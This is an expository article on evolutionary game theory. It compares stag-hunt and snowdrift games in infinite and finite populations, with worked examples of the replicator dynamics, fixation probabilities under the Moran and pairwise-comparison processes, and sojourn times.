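# Stag-Hunt and Snowdrift Games in Finite Populations: Invasion, Fixation and Time Spent in Mixed States

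## The two games and their outcomes in an infinite population

Evolutionary game theory studies populations whose members receive payoffs that depend on their own behaviour and on the behaviour of those they meet. Members pass on their behaviour according to these payoffs, either biologically, when payoffs affect the number of offspring, or culturally, when people copy those who do well. A behaviour's success therefore depends on how common it already is. The stag hunt is the standard two-player model of behaviours that do better as they spread, such as driving on a particular side of the road, and the snowdrift game is the standard model of behaviours that do better while they are rare.

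A short calculation gives the outcome of each game in an infinitely large population. In the stag hunt, everyone ends up using the same strategy, while the snowdrift game ends in a stable mixture of strategies. Real populations are finite, and in a finite population without mutation, any mixture eventually disappears. The questions are then which strategy takes over, how probable that is, and how long the population stays mixed beforehand. The infinite case comes first because the answers for finite populations depend on it.

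### The hunters and the drivers

The stag hunt goes back to a passage in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). Men hunting a deer all understood that each had to stay at his post, but any of them would have chased a hare that came within reach, without much concern for his companions. The philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out that the passage omits details such as what a hare is worth and whether the hunt would succeed even if everyone stayed put. In *The Stag Hunt* (2001), Skyrms assigned payoffs to the game. A hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other hunter does, two stag hunters get 4 each, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. He found the same structure in David Hume's example of two men rowing a boat, where a man who rows alone wastes his effort.

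Four letters describe any game of this kind. R is what a player gets when both cooperate, S when it cooperates alone, T when it defects alone and P when both defect. The letters come from the prisoner's dilemma, where they abbreviate reward, sucker's payoff, temptation and punishment. In the stag hunt, cooperating means hunting stag and the ordering is

R > T > P > S.

Skyrms's own payoffs have T = P, since his hare hunter does equally well whatever the other hunter does. He also counts games with T slightly above P as stag hunts, because a hare hunter may gain when the other hunter is not competing for the hare. The strict ordering above follows this wider usage.

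The snowdrift story has two drivers on opposite sides of a drift that blocks the road. Each can get out and shovel or stay in the warm car and hope that the other does the work. In the version on the tutorial page EvoLudo's *Cooperation in structured populations*, they have no means of communicating. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review written for physicists, spell out the payoffs. A clear road gives both drivers the benefit of getting home, whoever cleared it, and two shovellers split the cost of the labour. So R is the benefit minus half the cost, S is the benefit minus the whole cost, T is the full benefit and P is zero. If the benefit exceeds the cost, this gives

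T > R > S > P.

The snowdrift game's distinctive features follow from S > P, meaning that shovelling alone is better than spending the night in the car. Doebeli and Hauert (2005) note in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* that this inequality fails once the cost of shovelling exceeds the benefit of getting home. If the cost is still less than twice the benefit, two shovellers do better than two idlers, but a lone shoveller does worse than if both had idled. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, with T > R > P > S.

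Much of the mathematical literature uses a, b, c, d for R, S, T, P, with strategy A for cooperation and B for defection. *Stochastic evolutionary games in dynamic populations* (2015) uses this notation for the snowdrift game and gives two idle drivers a tiny positive payoff instead of zero, which does not change the payoff ordering. Many snowdrift authors, however, use b and c for benefit and cost.

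Biologists had earlier studied the snowdrift ordering in the hawk-dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price analysed in 1973. Two animals contest a resource of value V. Two doves share it, a hawk takes all of it from a dove, and two hawks fight until one suffers an injury that reduces its payoff by C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives the payoffs, with C greater than V. If dove counts as cooperation, they are R = V/2, S = 0, T = V and P = (V − C)/2. Since P is negative, T > R > S > P again. Chicken, in which two motorists drive at each other and the first to swerve loses face, has the same structure. The dynamics depend only on the values of the four payoffs, whatever they represent.

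### One pair of matrices

A single pair of games will serve as the running example. Each entry is the payoff to the player named on the left.

| Game | Player | Meets a cooperator | Meets a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Cooperator | R = 4 | S = 1 |
| Stag hunt | Defector | T = 3 | P = 2 |
| Snowdrift | Cooperator | R = 3 | S = 2 |
| Snowdrift | Defector | T = 4 | P = 1 |

Both games use the same four payoffs with the rows swapped, so a snowdrift cooperator earns what a stag-hunt defector earns, and vice versa. Any advantage of cooperation in one game is therefore an equal disadvantage in the other. A third arrangement of the four numbers, R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 2, gives the prisoner's dilemma that Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006) use for comparison in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*. In that game, a defector earns one more than a cooperator against either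 type of opponent.

Both matrices in the table can be derived from known games by adding a constant to every payoff. A snowdrift game with benefit 3 and cost 2 has payoffs R = 2, S = 1, T = 3 and P = 0, and adding 1 to each gives the snowdrift matrix. A hawk-dove game with V = 2 and C = 4 has payoffs 1, 0, 2 and −1 in the same order, and adding 2 to each gives the same matrix. The stag hunt matrix is Szabó and Fáth's example with 1 added to each payoff.

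These additions do not change the dynamics here. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) states that, for the equation introduced below, adding a constant to every entry in a column of the payoff matrix leaves the dynamics unchanged. A column lists what each strategy earns against one opponent, so the constant raises every strategy's payoff against that opponent equally and preserves the differences between them.

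### The replicator equation

Let x be the share of cooperators in the population. If individuals meet at random and the population is so large that a player's own presence makes no difference, a player meets a cooperator with probability x and a defector with probability 1 − x. The average payoffs are

π_A = xR + (1 − x)S for cooperators,

π_B = xT + (1 − x)P for defectors.

The replicator equation assumes that the share of a strategy grows, in proportion to its present size, at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population average. For cooperators this means dx/dt = x(π_A − π̄), where π̄ = xπ_A + (1 − x)π_B. Substituting the average and collecting terms gives

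dx/dt = x(1 − x)(π_A − π_B).

The factor x(1 − x) is zero when one strategy is absent and positive otherwise. It affects how fast the population changes, while the sign of the payoff difference determines the direction. Equivalently, the ratio of cooperators to defectors grows exponentially at the rate π_A − π_B. If cooperators' payoff stayed 1 higher than defectors', the ratio would be multiplied by about 2.7 in each unit of time.

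Written out, the payoff difference is a straight line in x:

π_A − π_B = (S − P) − x(T + S − R − P).

Setting it to zero gives the share of cooperators at which both strategies earn the same, the interior equilibrium:

x* = (S − P)/(T + S − R − P).

The formula describes a mixture only if its value is strictly between 0 and 1. The payoff orderings of both games guarantee this, because S − P and T − R have the same sign and the denominator is their sum. Both differences are positive in the snowdrift game and negative in the stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma they have opposite signs, so no interior equilibrium exists and defection takes over from every mixed starting point.

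For the snowdrift game in its benefit-and-cost form, the formula reduces to 1 − cost/(2 × benefit − cost), as Doebeli and Hauert report. With benefit 3 and cost 2, this is 1 − 2/4, or one half. *Heterogeneous fragmentation of empty sites promotes cooperation in phenotypically diverse populations* (2025) uses the same fraction, cost/(2 × benefit − cost), to measure the cost of cooperation. For hawk-dove, the formula gives a share of 1 − V/C for doves and therefore V/C for hawks; both equal one half when V = 2 and C = 4.

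### Why one half repels in one game and attracts in the other

The running stag hunt example has S − P = −1 and T + S − R − P = −2, so x* = 1/2 and the payoff difference is 2x − 1. The running snowdrift example has S − P = 1 and T + S − R − P = 2, so x* is also 1/2, but the payoff difference is 1 − 2x. The two games therefore have the same equilibrium, but at any other x their payoff differences have opposite signs.

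| Share of cooperators | Stag hunt: π_A, π_B | Snowdrift: π_A, π_B |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.75, 2.25 | 2.25, 1.75 |
| 1/2 | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| 3/4 | 3.25, 2.75 | 2.75, 3.25 |

In a stag-hunt population where a quarter of the members cooperate, cooperators earn less than defectors, so their share falls, which makes cooperation even less rewarding and reduces their share further. Above one half, the same feedback increases their share. The population moves away from x* and ends up uniform, and which strategy prevails depends only on the side of x* on which the population started. Hofbauer and Sigmund call this bistability. Games with this property are coordination games, in which each strategy is the best reply to itself.

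The snowdrift game is a coexistence game because each strategy is the best reply to the other. When a quarter of the population cooperates, cooperators earn more than defectors, and their share rises to one half, where both strategies earn the same. The share also falls to one half if it starts at three quarters.

Because the two payoff differences are exact negatives of each other, the two equations are too:

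stag hunt: dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2x − 1),

snowdrift: dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(2x − 1).

The running snowdrift game follows the same trajectories as the running stag hunt, but backwards in time. Small deviations from x* grow at rate 1/2 in the stag hunt and shrink at the same rate in the snowdrift game. A snowdrift population that starts with 10% cooperators takes about 8.4 units of time to reach 49% and approaches 50% without ever reaching it.

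Neither process maximises the average payoff. In a stag-hunt population that starts just below one half, the average falls from 2.5 to 2, although everyone would earn 4 if all cooperated. The snowdrift population settles at an average of 2.5, but universal cooperation would give 3. For this reason, Doebeli and Hauert classify the snowdrift game as a social dilemma even though cooperators survive in it.

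### Evolutionarily stable strategies

Before they had the replicator equation, biologists used the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) to ask which behaviours could last. Maynard Smith introduced the concept in a 1972 essay on the evolution of fighting, and his 1973 article with Price made it widely known. He credited Price with the underlying idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory*, he remarked that Price was "better at having ideas than at publishing them".

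A strategy σ is evolutionarily stable if, against every other strategy μ, one of two conditions holds:

- σ earns more against σ than μ does, or
- σ and μ earn the same against σ, but σ earns more against μ than μ earns against itself.

The first condition covers the usual situation, in which a few mutants meet almost only residents. If mutants do as well as residents in those meetings, the second condition applies, and the rare meetings between mutants determine the outcome.

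In the stag hunt, cooperation is an ESS because R = 4 exceeds T = 3, and defection is an ESS because P = 2 exceeds S = 1. An ESS resists invasion only by small groups of mutants. Hofbauer and Sigmund define the invasion barrier as the share of mutants below which selection eliminates them. In this stag hunt, the barrier is one half for either strategy because x* lies midway between all-defection and all-cooperation.

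Neither pure strategy is an ESS in the snowdrift game, because a defector among cooperators earns 4 where they earn 3, and a cooperator among defectors earns 2 where they earn 1. The stable strategy is to cooperate with probability one half. Every strategy earns 2.5 on average against a player who does this, so the first ESS condition fails and stability depends on the second. Against a mutant that cooperates with probability q, the resident earns 1.5 + 2q, while the mutant earns 1 + 4q − 2q² against its own kind. The difference is 2(q − 1/2)², which is positive for every q other than one half, so the mixed strategy meets the second condition. In the stag hunt the same calculation gives −2(q − 1/2)², so the half-and-half strategy fails the condition against every mutant.

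A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other. Hawk and dove form such a pair, as do shovelling and idling in the snowdrift game. The Stanford Encyclopedia article's claim that hawk-dove has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies is therefore true only of pairs in which both players do the same thing. If the members of a population cannot tell who should take which role, the population cannot settle on a pair with different strategies, so only the mixture remains.

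A cooperative share of one half can also arise in two ways. Every individual may toss a coin before each encounter, or half of the individuals may always cooperate while the other half never do. The replicator equation for the share of cooperative acts is the same in both cases. Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers (2026), in *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games*, show that chance makes the two cases differ in a finite population. When coin-tossers compete with pure hawks and pure doves, random fluctuations favour the coin-tossers, but their probability of taking over stays below one however large the population is. When they don't take over, a long-lasting mixture of pure hawks and pure doves survives. In the following sections, each individual plays one pure strategy, so a mixture always means that two types coexist.

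### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Cooperation and defection are both ESSs in the stag hunt. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria for choosing between the two equilibria. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if everyone earns more in it than in the other. Universal cooperation is always the payoff-dominant equilibrium, because R > P.

Risk dominance concerns a player who has no idea what the other will do and treats both choices as equally likely. The strategy that earns more under those odds is risk-dominant. Cooperation earns (R + S)/2 and defection (T + P)/2, so cooperation is risk-dominant if

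R + S > T + P.

The same comparison shows which strategy does better in a population when x = 1/2. In a coordination game the advantage of cooperation rises with x, so if it is positive at x = 1/2, x* must lie below 1/2. The risk-dominant strategy therefore wins from the larger range of starting points.

In Skyrms's version, hunting stag is payoff-dominant, but hunting hare is risk-dominant because a stag hunter expects a payoff of 2 and a hare hunter 3 when the partner is equally likely to hunt either. The interior equilibrium is at 3/4, so selection favors stag hunters only when they make up more than three quarters of the population. In the long run, rare random changes of strategy tend to leave a population at the risk-dominant equilibrium.

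In the stag hunt used as the running example, R + S = T + P = 5, so neither strategy is risk-dominant and each wins from half of the possible starting points. If one strategy has the better chance in a finite population, risk dominance cannot explain why.

### What the equation leaves out

The replicator equation lets x vary continuously between 0 and 1. Hofbauer and Sigmund say this assumes either that the population is infinitely large or that x is an expected value over many populations. In the second case, x may not describe any single population, since an average of one half could come from a thousand evenly mixed populations, or from five hundred in which everyone cooperates and five hundred in which nobody does.

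Smoothness also means that a declining strategy never reaches zero. In the running stag hunt example, the fraction of cooperators falls from 10% to below one in a thousand after about 5 units of time, and later below one in a million. A population of a thousand individuals cannot contain a fraction of a cooperator, so cooperation disappears when the last cooperator dies or switches strategy. Without mutation it cannot return, because offspring inherit their parents' strategies and imitators can copy only strategies that are still present.

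In a finite population, reproduction and imitation are random, so the strategy with the lower payoff sometimes gains a member. From any mixture of N individuals, at most N − 1 replacements in the same direction are enough to remove one of the two strategies. Such a run may be very improbable, but it has some probability p greater than zero. The chance that a mixture outlasts m successive opportunities for such a run is at most (1 − p)^m, which approaches zero as m grows. Every mixture therefore ends eventually, including the one at x* = 1/2 in the snowdrift game, which is permanent under the replicator equation. In the stag hunt, a lone cooperator among defectors now has a positive chance of taking over the population, whereas under the replicator equation its line always dies out.

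The argument gives no useful estimate of how long fixation takes. Traulsen and colleagues point out that in the snowdrift game this time can become arbitrarily long as selection grows stronger, because selection keeps pushing the population back towards the mixture and only chance can move it away.

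## How a finite population is modelled

A population of N individuals playing one of these games has N + 1 possible states, one for each number of cooperators i from 0 to N. The uniform state it reaches and the time it takes depend on how individuals replace one another. In the Moran process they reproduce and die, and in pairwise comparison they imitate each other. Both processes change at most one individual per step, so i rises by one, falls by one or stays the same, which makes exact solutions possible. The Wright–Fisher process replaces the whole population at once, and Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, note that its fixation probabilities have no exact formula.

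### Payoffs from N − 1 partners

In both processes, each individual plays against all N − 1 others but not against itself. If the population contains i cooperators, each of them has i − 1 cooperating partners and N − i defecting ones. A defector has i cooperating partners and N − i − 1 defecting ones. The average payoffs are

π_A = [(i − 1)R + (N − i)S]/(N − 1) for cooperators,

π_B = [iT + (N − i − 1)P]/(N − 1) for defectors.

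A defector therefore always has one more cooperating partner than a cooperator has. Cooperating partners are the better ones to have in both running games, so this gives defectors a small advantage that the replicator equation leaves out. With the running payoffs, the differences are

stag hunt: π_A − π_B = (2i − N − 2)/(N − 1),

snowdrift: π_A − π_B = (N − 2i − 2)/(N − 1).

When exactly half of the population cooperates, defectors earn 2/(N − 1) more than cooperators in either game. The two strategies earn the same when there are (N + 2)/2 cooperators in the stag hunt and (N − 2)/2 in the snowdrift game. This shift of one individual from N/2 hardly matters in a population of a thousand, but in a population of four it moves the equilibrium from two cooperators to three in the stag hunt and to one in the snowdrift game.

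Some models use the sum of the payoffs from all partners instead of the average. The sum grows with the number of partners, so the same payoff matrix produces stronger selection in a larger population. All formulas below use averages.

### One step of the Moran process

Patrick Moran proposed his process in 1958 as a model of genes in a population of constant size. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, and Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, let the payoffs from a game determine who reproduces. A step has two parts:

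1. One individual produces an identical offspring. Each individual's chance of being the parent is proportional to its fitness.
2. The offspring replaces a member of the population drawn at random, with equal chances for all N. The draw may fall on the parent.

Fitness is a weighted average of a background value of 1, which is the same for everyone, and the payoff from the game:

f = 1 − w + wπ.

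The weight w, between 0 and 1, is the selection intensity. At w = 0 the game has no effect, and the number of cooperators changes by chance alone. At w = 1 fitness equals payoff. Much of the theory assumes weak selection (w close to 0), partly because this simplifies the mathematics and partly because a game is usually only one of many influences on an individual's success.

The number of cooperators rises if a cooperator reproduces and a defector dies, and falls in the opposite case. The probabilities are

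p⁺(i) = [i f_A/(i f_A + (N − i) f_B)] × (N − i)/N,

p⁻(i) = [(N − i) f_B/(i f_A + (N − i) f_B)] × i/N.

In a population of one stag hunter and three hare hunters with w = 1, the stag hunter earns 1 from every partner and has fitness 1. Each hare hunter earns 3 from the stag hunter and 2 from each of the other two hare hunters, so its fitness is the average, 7/3. Total fitness is 8, so the stag hunter is the parent with probability 1/8, and its offspring replaces a hare hunter with probability 3/4. The number of stag hunters therefore rises to two with probability 1/8 × 3/4 = 3/32. It falls to zero with probability 7/8 × 1/4 = 7/32 and stays at one with probability 22/32.

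Because fitness determines a probability, it cannot be negative. With the hawk-dove payoffs 1, 0, 2 and −1 from the previous section, a hawk surrounded by hawks would have fitness −1 at w = 1. In a large population, w can be at most about one half with these payoffs. Traulsen and Hauert describe how to avoid this restriction by defining fitness as the exponential e^(wπ), which is positive for every payoff, so w can take any positive value.

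### One step of pairwise comparison

Pairwise comparison describes people who copy each other, although the same mathematics can represent one organism displacing another. Two individuals are involved in each step:

1. A focal individual and a role model come from two random draws from the population.
2. The focal individual adopts the role model's strategy with a probability that increases with the role model's payoff advantage.

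The usual choice for this probability is the Fermi function from statistical physics:

1/(1 + e^(−β(π_role model − π_focal))).

Selection intensity is now β, which can be zero or any positive number. It corresponds to inverse temperature in physics, so payoffs matter little at high temperatures. At β = 0, the focal individual copies the role model with probability one half, whatever the payoffs. At β = 1, the probability of copying is 0.73 if the role model earns 1 more and 0.27 if the role model earns 1 less. At β = 5, these probabilities are 0.993 and 0.007. In the limit of infinite β, only the order of the two payoffs matters, and individuals never copy anyone who earns less.

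The number of cooperators changes only if the two individuals play different strategies. It rises when a defector copies a cooperator and falls when a cooperator copies a defector:

p⁺(i) = (i/N) × ((N − i)/N) × 1/(1 + e^(−β(π_A − π_B))),

p⁻(i) = (i/N) × ((N − i)/N) × 1/(1 + e^(β(π_A − π_B))).

In the 2006 article that introduced the process under this name, Traulsen and colleagues sum payoffs over all partners, so multiplying their β by N − 1 gives the β used here. For example, their β = 0.05 in a population of 20 corresponds to β = 0.95 here.

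Traulsen, Pacheco and Nowak (2007), in *Pairwise Comparison and Selection Temperature in Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, list two practical advantages of pairwise comparison over the Moran process. First, it depends only on payoff differences, so payoffs may be negative and adding a constant to all of them changes nothing. Second, selection can be much stronger. In the running examples, payoffs near the equilibrium are about 2.5. Even at the maximum selection strength, w = 1, a small payoff difference in the Moran process with linear fitness therefore changes the logarithm of the fitness ratio by about that difference divided by 2.5, which is about as strong as pairwise comparison with β = 0.4.

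### From single steps to fixation

Let φ_i be the probability that a population with i cooperators ends up with N of them. Two values are known at once: φ_0 = 0, because nobody is left to copy or reproduce cooperation, and φ_N = 1. For every mixed state, the probability before a step must equal the average of the probabilities after it:

φ_i = p⁻(i)φ_(i−1) + [1 − p⁻(i) − p⁺(i)]φ_i + p⁺(i)φ_(i+1).

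Subtracting φ_i from both sides and rearranging gives

φ_(i+1) − φ_i = [p⁻(i)/p⁺(i)] × (φ_i − φ_(i−1)).

Each additional cooperator raises the fixation probability by some amount, and this equation shows how one increase determines the next. The first is φ_1 itself. The second is φ_1 multiplied by the ratio of downward to upward steps at i = 1, the third also includes the ratio at i = 2, and so on. Write q_k for the product of these ratios from i = 1 to i = k, with q_0 = 1. The N increases are then φ_1q_0, φ_1q_1 and so on up to φ_1q_(N−1). Since they raise the probability from 0 to 1, they add up to 1, which gives

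φ_1 = 1/(q_0 + q_1 + … + q_(N−1)).

For a population that starts with i cooperators, the first i increases add up to

φ_i = (q_0 + … + q_(i−1))/(q_0 + … + q_(N−1)).

The same sum gives the chance of a lone defector among N − 1 cooperators. It takes over exactly when the cooperators fail to, so its probability is 1 − φ_(N−1), or

q_(N−1)/(q_0 + … + q_(N−1)).

The last product, q_(N−1), is therefore the lone defector's fixation probability divided by the lone cooperator's. If payoffs have no effect, every ratio is 1, the sum is N, and a single mutant of either type fixates with probability 1/N. The literature measures selection against this neutral value.

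The fixation probability depends on the transition probabilities only through the ratio p⁻(i)/p⁺(i), so steps in which nothing changes do not affect it. This ratio is f_B/f_A in the Moran process and e^(−β(π_A − π_B)) in pairwise comparison. With exponential fitness, the Moran ratio has the same form as the pairwise comparison ratio, with w in place of β, so the two processes give identical fixation probabilities at any selection intensity. With linear fitness, they agree only under weak selection, where both ratios are close to 1 − w(π_A − π_B).

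The Moran process and pairwise comparison have different fixation times even when their fixation probabilities are the same. Without selection, the focal individual in pairwise comparison takes only half of its opportunities to switch, while every birth in the Moran process goes ahead. A neutral mutant therefore takes twice as many steps to fixate under pairwise comparison, which explains the factor of 2 between the neutral terms in *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008).

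### Four individuals

The calculation for a population of four fits in a small table. It uses the Moran process with fitness equal to payoff, so the ratio of downward to upward step probabilities is π_B/π_A.

| Game | Cooperators | π_A | π_B | π_B/π_A | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 1 | 1 | 7/3 | 7/3 | 7/3 |
| Stag hunt | 2 | 2 | 8/3 | 4/3 | 28/9 |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 28/9 |
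| Snowdrift | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Snowdrift | 2 | 7/3 | 3 | 9/7 | 9/7 |
| Snowdrift | 3 | 8/3 | 4 | 3/2 | 27/14 |

Each q is the product of the ratios from the first row through its own. With q_0 = 1, the stag-hunt values sum to 1 + 7/3 + 28/9 + 28/9 = 86/9. A lone stag hunter therefore takes over with probability 9/86, about 10.5%, and a lone hare hunter with probability 28/86, about 32.6%. The snowdrift values sum to 73/14, so a lone cooperator takes over with probability 14/73, about 19.2%, and a lone defector with probability 27/73, about 37.0%. A neutral mutant takes over with probability 25%.

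Defectors do better than neutral mutants in both games, and cooperators do worse, although both games have x* = 1/2. This is because each defector has one more cooperating partner than each cooperator has. In a population of four, stag hunters never earn more than hare hunters, and they earn as much only when there are three of them. In the snowdrift game, a lone cooperator earns the same as the defectors, but two or more cooperators each earn less than a defector.

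These probabilities also depend on the overall level of payoffs. Adding 10 to every entry of the stag-hunt matrix raises the lone stag hunter's chance of fixation from 10.5% to 22.3%, because a fitness of 11 against 12.3 is a much smaller relative disadvantage than 1 against 2.3. Two matrices with the same payoff differences can therefore have different fixation probabilities in the linear Moran process.

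### A hill and a valley

For larger populations the individual ratios become tedious, so it helps to draw them as a landscape whose height at k is log q_k. Between k − 1 and k, the height changes by the logarithm of p⁻(k)/p⁺(k), which is positive if a population with k cooperators is more likely to lose one than to gain one. Selection therefore pushes the population downhill, and only a run of chance events can take it uphill.

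Under pairwise comparison, the heights for the running games have simple formulas:

stag hunt: log q_k = βk(N + 1 − k)/(N − 1),

snowdrift: log q_k = −βk(N − 3 − k)/(N − 1).

For N = 20 and β = 1 they give the following values.

| k | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 4.7 | 2 |
| Snowdrift | 0 | −3.2 | −3.7 | −1.6 | 2 |

The stag-hunt landscape has a hill in the middle. A lone mutant of either type starts near the foot of the hill and has to cross it to take over. The snowdrift landscape has a valley, and a population has to climb out of it before either strategy can disappear. The prisoner's dilemma landscape slopes in one direction, and a landscape without selection is flat. With four individuals, the hill and the valley are incomplete. The stag-hunt landscape rises and then levels off, while the snowdrift landscape starts level and then rises.

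In both running examples, the last height is 2β for any population size, so a lone defector is e^(2β) times as likely to take over as a lone cooperator, or about 7.4 times at β = 1. This difference comes entirely from the defectors' additional partner, which adds 2/(N − 1) to their payoff advantage in each of the N − 1 mixed states, for a total of 2. The rest of the payoff difference cancels between the two halves of the landscape.

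The landscape also shows how much the starting point matters. φ_i is the share of the total sum that lies to the left of i, so it rises steeply where q_k is large and hardly at all where q_k is small. In the stag hunt the largest terms are at the top of the hill, so with N = 20 and β = 1, five cooperators take over with probability 2.5% and fifteen with probability 91%. In the snowdrift game the largest terms are at the edges, so the same change in the starting number raises the probability only from 13% to 16%. Most populations first move to the bottom of the valley, and from there the starting point no longer affects which way they leave. *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics* (2025) investigates when such plateaux and jumps in the fixation probability indicate stable and unstable equilibria of the replicator equation as N grows.

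Zhou and Qian (2011), in *Fixation, transient landscape and diffusion's dilemma in stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, worked out the landscape for large populations in the Moran process. Its height is approximately N times a fixed curve ψ(x), where x is the share of cooperators, so a larger population has proportionally higher hills and deeper valleys in the same places. The replicator equation always moves x downhill on ψ. Zhou and Qian also considered a population in which the last member of each type cannot disappear. The share of time this population spends in a state falls roughly exponentially with the landscape's height there, so it is usually in a state where the landscape is low.

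Zhou and Qian also used the landscape to test a common shortcut, which replaces the individual steps with a diffusion, a continuous random motion with the same average and variance. The diffusion works well near the bottom of a valley, but climbing depends on long runs of improbable steps, whose probability it gets wrong. They demonstrated the error in a simple chain with constant step probabilities. If steps away from the target are twice as likely as steps towards it, their formulas imply that the diffusion underestimates the time to climb 100 steps by a factor of about 19. In a coordination game, the error can even change which strategy the model favours in the long run.

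Replacing the exact sum of the q_k with an integral is safer, because it leaves the steps unchanged. In pairwise comparison, log q_k is quadratic in k, so the integral has a closed form in terms of the error function, familiar from the normal distribution. Traulsen and colleagues derived this formula for any selection intensity and any starting number of cooperators. Even in a population of 20, it closely matched the fraction of simulated runs in which cooperators took over, based on 10,000 runs for each starting number.

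### How long each state lasts

Fixation probabilities do not measure how long fixation takes. The sojourn time of a state is the average number of steps the population spends in it before becoming uniform. In *The mechanics of stochastic slowdown in evolutionary games*, Altrock, Traulsen and Galla (2012) stress that this count includes returns to the state and steps in which nothing changes. The sojourn times of all mixed states add up to the average time until one strategy disappears.

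To calculate them, collect the probabilities of moving between mixed states in a matrix M with N − 1 rows and columns. The entry of Mⁿ in row i and column j is the probability that a population which started with i cooperators is still mixed after n steps and now has j. Adding these probabilities over all n gives the expected number of steps in j:

F = I + M + M² + … = (I − M)⁻¹.

Here I is the identity matrix, and F is the fundamental matrix. Its entry F_ij is the sojourn time in state j for a population that starts in state i.

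For one stag hunter in a population of four, only the first row is necessary. Let t_1, t_2 and t_3 be the expected numbers of steps with one, two and three stag hunters. Each equals the expected number of arrivals from neighbouring states plus the steps in which the population stays put, and t_1 also includes the starting step:

t_1 = 1 + (11/16)t_1 + (2/7)t_2,

t_2 = (3/32)t_1 + (1/2)t_2 + (3/16)t_3,

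t_3 = (3/14)t_2 + (5/8)t_3.

The last equation gives t_3 = (4/7)t_2, and substituting this into the second gives t_2 = (21/88)t_1. The first equation then gives t_1 = 176/43, or 4.09 steps, so t_2 = 42/43 and t_3 = 24/43.

These averages include the many runs in which the stag hunter's line dies out. Multiplying each F_ij by φ_j/φ_i gives the conditional sojourn time, which is the average over only the runs in which the line takes over. The factor φ_j is the probability that a visit to state j leads to fixation, and dividing by φ_i makes the average one over successful runs. For a lone stag hunter, the factors φ_j/φ_i for the states with two and three stag hunters are 30/9 and 58/9. The conditional sojourn times add up to the conditional fixation time.

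| Lone mutant, N = 4 | Runs counted | 1 mutant | 2 mutants | 3 mutants | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunter | All | 4.09 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 5.63 |
| Stag hunter | Takeovers | 4.09 | 3.26 | 3.60 | 10.95 |
| Neutral | All | 4 | 2 | 1.33 | 7.33 |
| Neutral | Takeovers | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Snowdrift cooperator | All | 4.31 | 2.19 | 1.15 | 7.65 |
| Snowdrift cooperator | Takeovers | 4.31 | 4.38 | 3.78 | 12.47 |

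A neutral mutant that takes over spends four steps in each mixed state. In a population of size N, it spends N steps in each of the N − 1 mixed states, for the total of N(N − 1) steps that Antal and Scheuring calculated for the neutral game in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*. The stag hunter takes over slightly faster than the neutral mutant and the snowdrift cooperator slightly more slowly, a difference that becomes enormous in large populations. For each type, the time with one mutant is the same in both rows because the time spent in the starting state does not affect the eventual outcome.

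In *The Impact of Time Delay on Mutant Fixation in Evolutionary Games*, Mohamadichamgavi and Broom (2024) found the same pattern in populations of five with different payoffs. In successful runs, the state with two mutants had the shortest sojourn time in the stag hunt and the longest in the snowdrift game. In their version of the Moran process, the offspring never replaces its own parent. This makes every change N/(N − 1) times as likely, so fixation probabilities stay the same and all times are multiplied by (N − 1)/N. Under this rule, the stag hunter's takeover in the table would last 8.2 steps instead of 10.95.

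The main subject is a population in which fitness depends on how many mutants there were some steps earlier. The current number of mutants then no longer determines what can happen next, so each state must also record the recent past. The fundamental matrix still gives the answer, but it quickly becomes very large. A population of five with a delay of six steps has 1,398 states. A population of twelve with a delay of nine has 160,875, and its matrix would require about 207 gigabytes of memory.

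They found that, in small populations, delay hurts a lone stag hunter and helps a lone snowdrift cooperator. When the delay is very long, both strategies keep the fitness they had when there was a single mutant. In the running example with four individuals, the stag hunter's chance of fixation falls from 10.5% to 27/580, or 4.7%, because its line no longer gains fitness as it becomes more common. The snowdrift cooperator's chance rises from 19.2% to the neutral 25%, because its line no longer loses fitness as it spreads.

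## When selection favours invasion but not takeover, and the reverse

Selection favours invasion when a lone mutant earns more than the residents. It favours takeover when the mutant's line fixes with a probability above 1/N, the chance for a neutral mutant in a population of size N. If fitness is constant, either both conditions hold or neither does. Sample and Allen (2016) start from this case in *The limits of weak selection and large population size in evolutionary game theory*. When every mutant has fitness 1 + s and every resident has fitness 1, the mutant's fixation probability exceeds 1/N exactly when s is positive, whatever the population size. In a game, the mutant's advantage changes as its line grows, so an early advantage can become a disadvantage, or the reverse.

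### The invasion condition

A lone cooperator has only defecting partners, so it earns b (the letters a, b, c and d stand for R, S, T and P). Each defector has one cooperating partner and N − 2 defecting ones. The cooperator earns more than the defectors if

b(N − 1) > c + d(N − 2).

In a large population, a lone cooperator has little effect on the defectors' average payoff, so the condition for selection to favour its invasion approaches b > d, as under the replicator equation. In a population of two, the condition becomes b > c, because the two individuals play only each other. This condition fails in both the stag hunt and the snowdrift game, because a defector always earns more than a cooperating partner (c > b). If fitness equals payoff, a lone cooperator in a population of two takes over with probability b/(b + c). This probability is 1/4 in the stag hunt example and 1/3 in the snowdrift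 example, compared with 1/2 for a neutral mutant.

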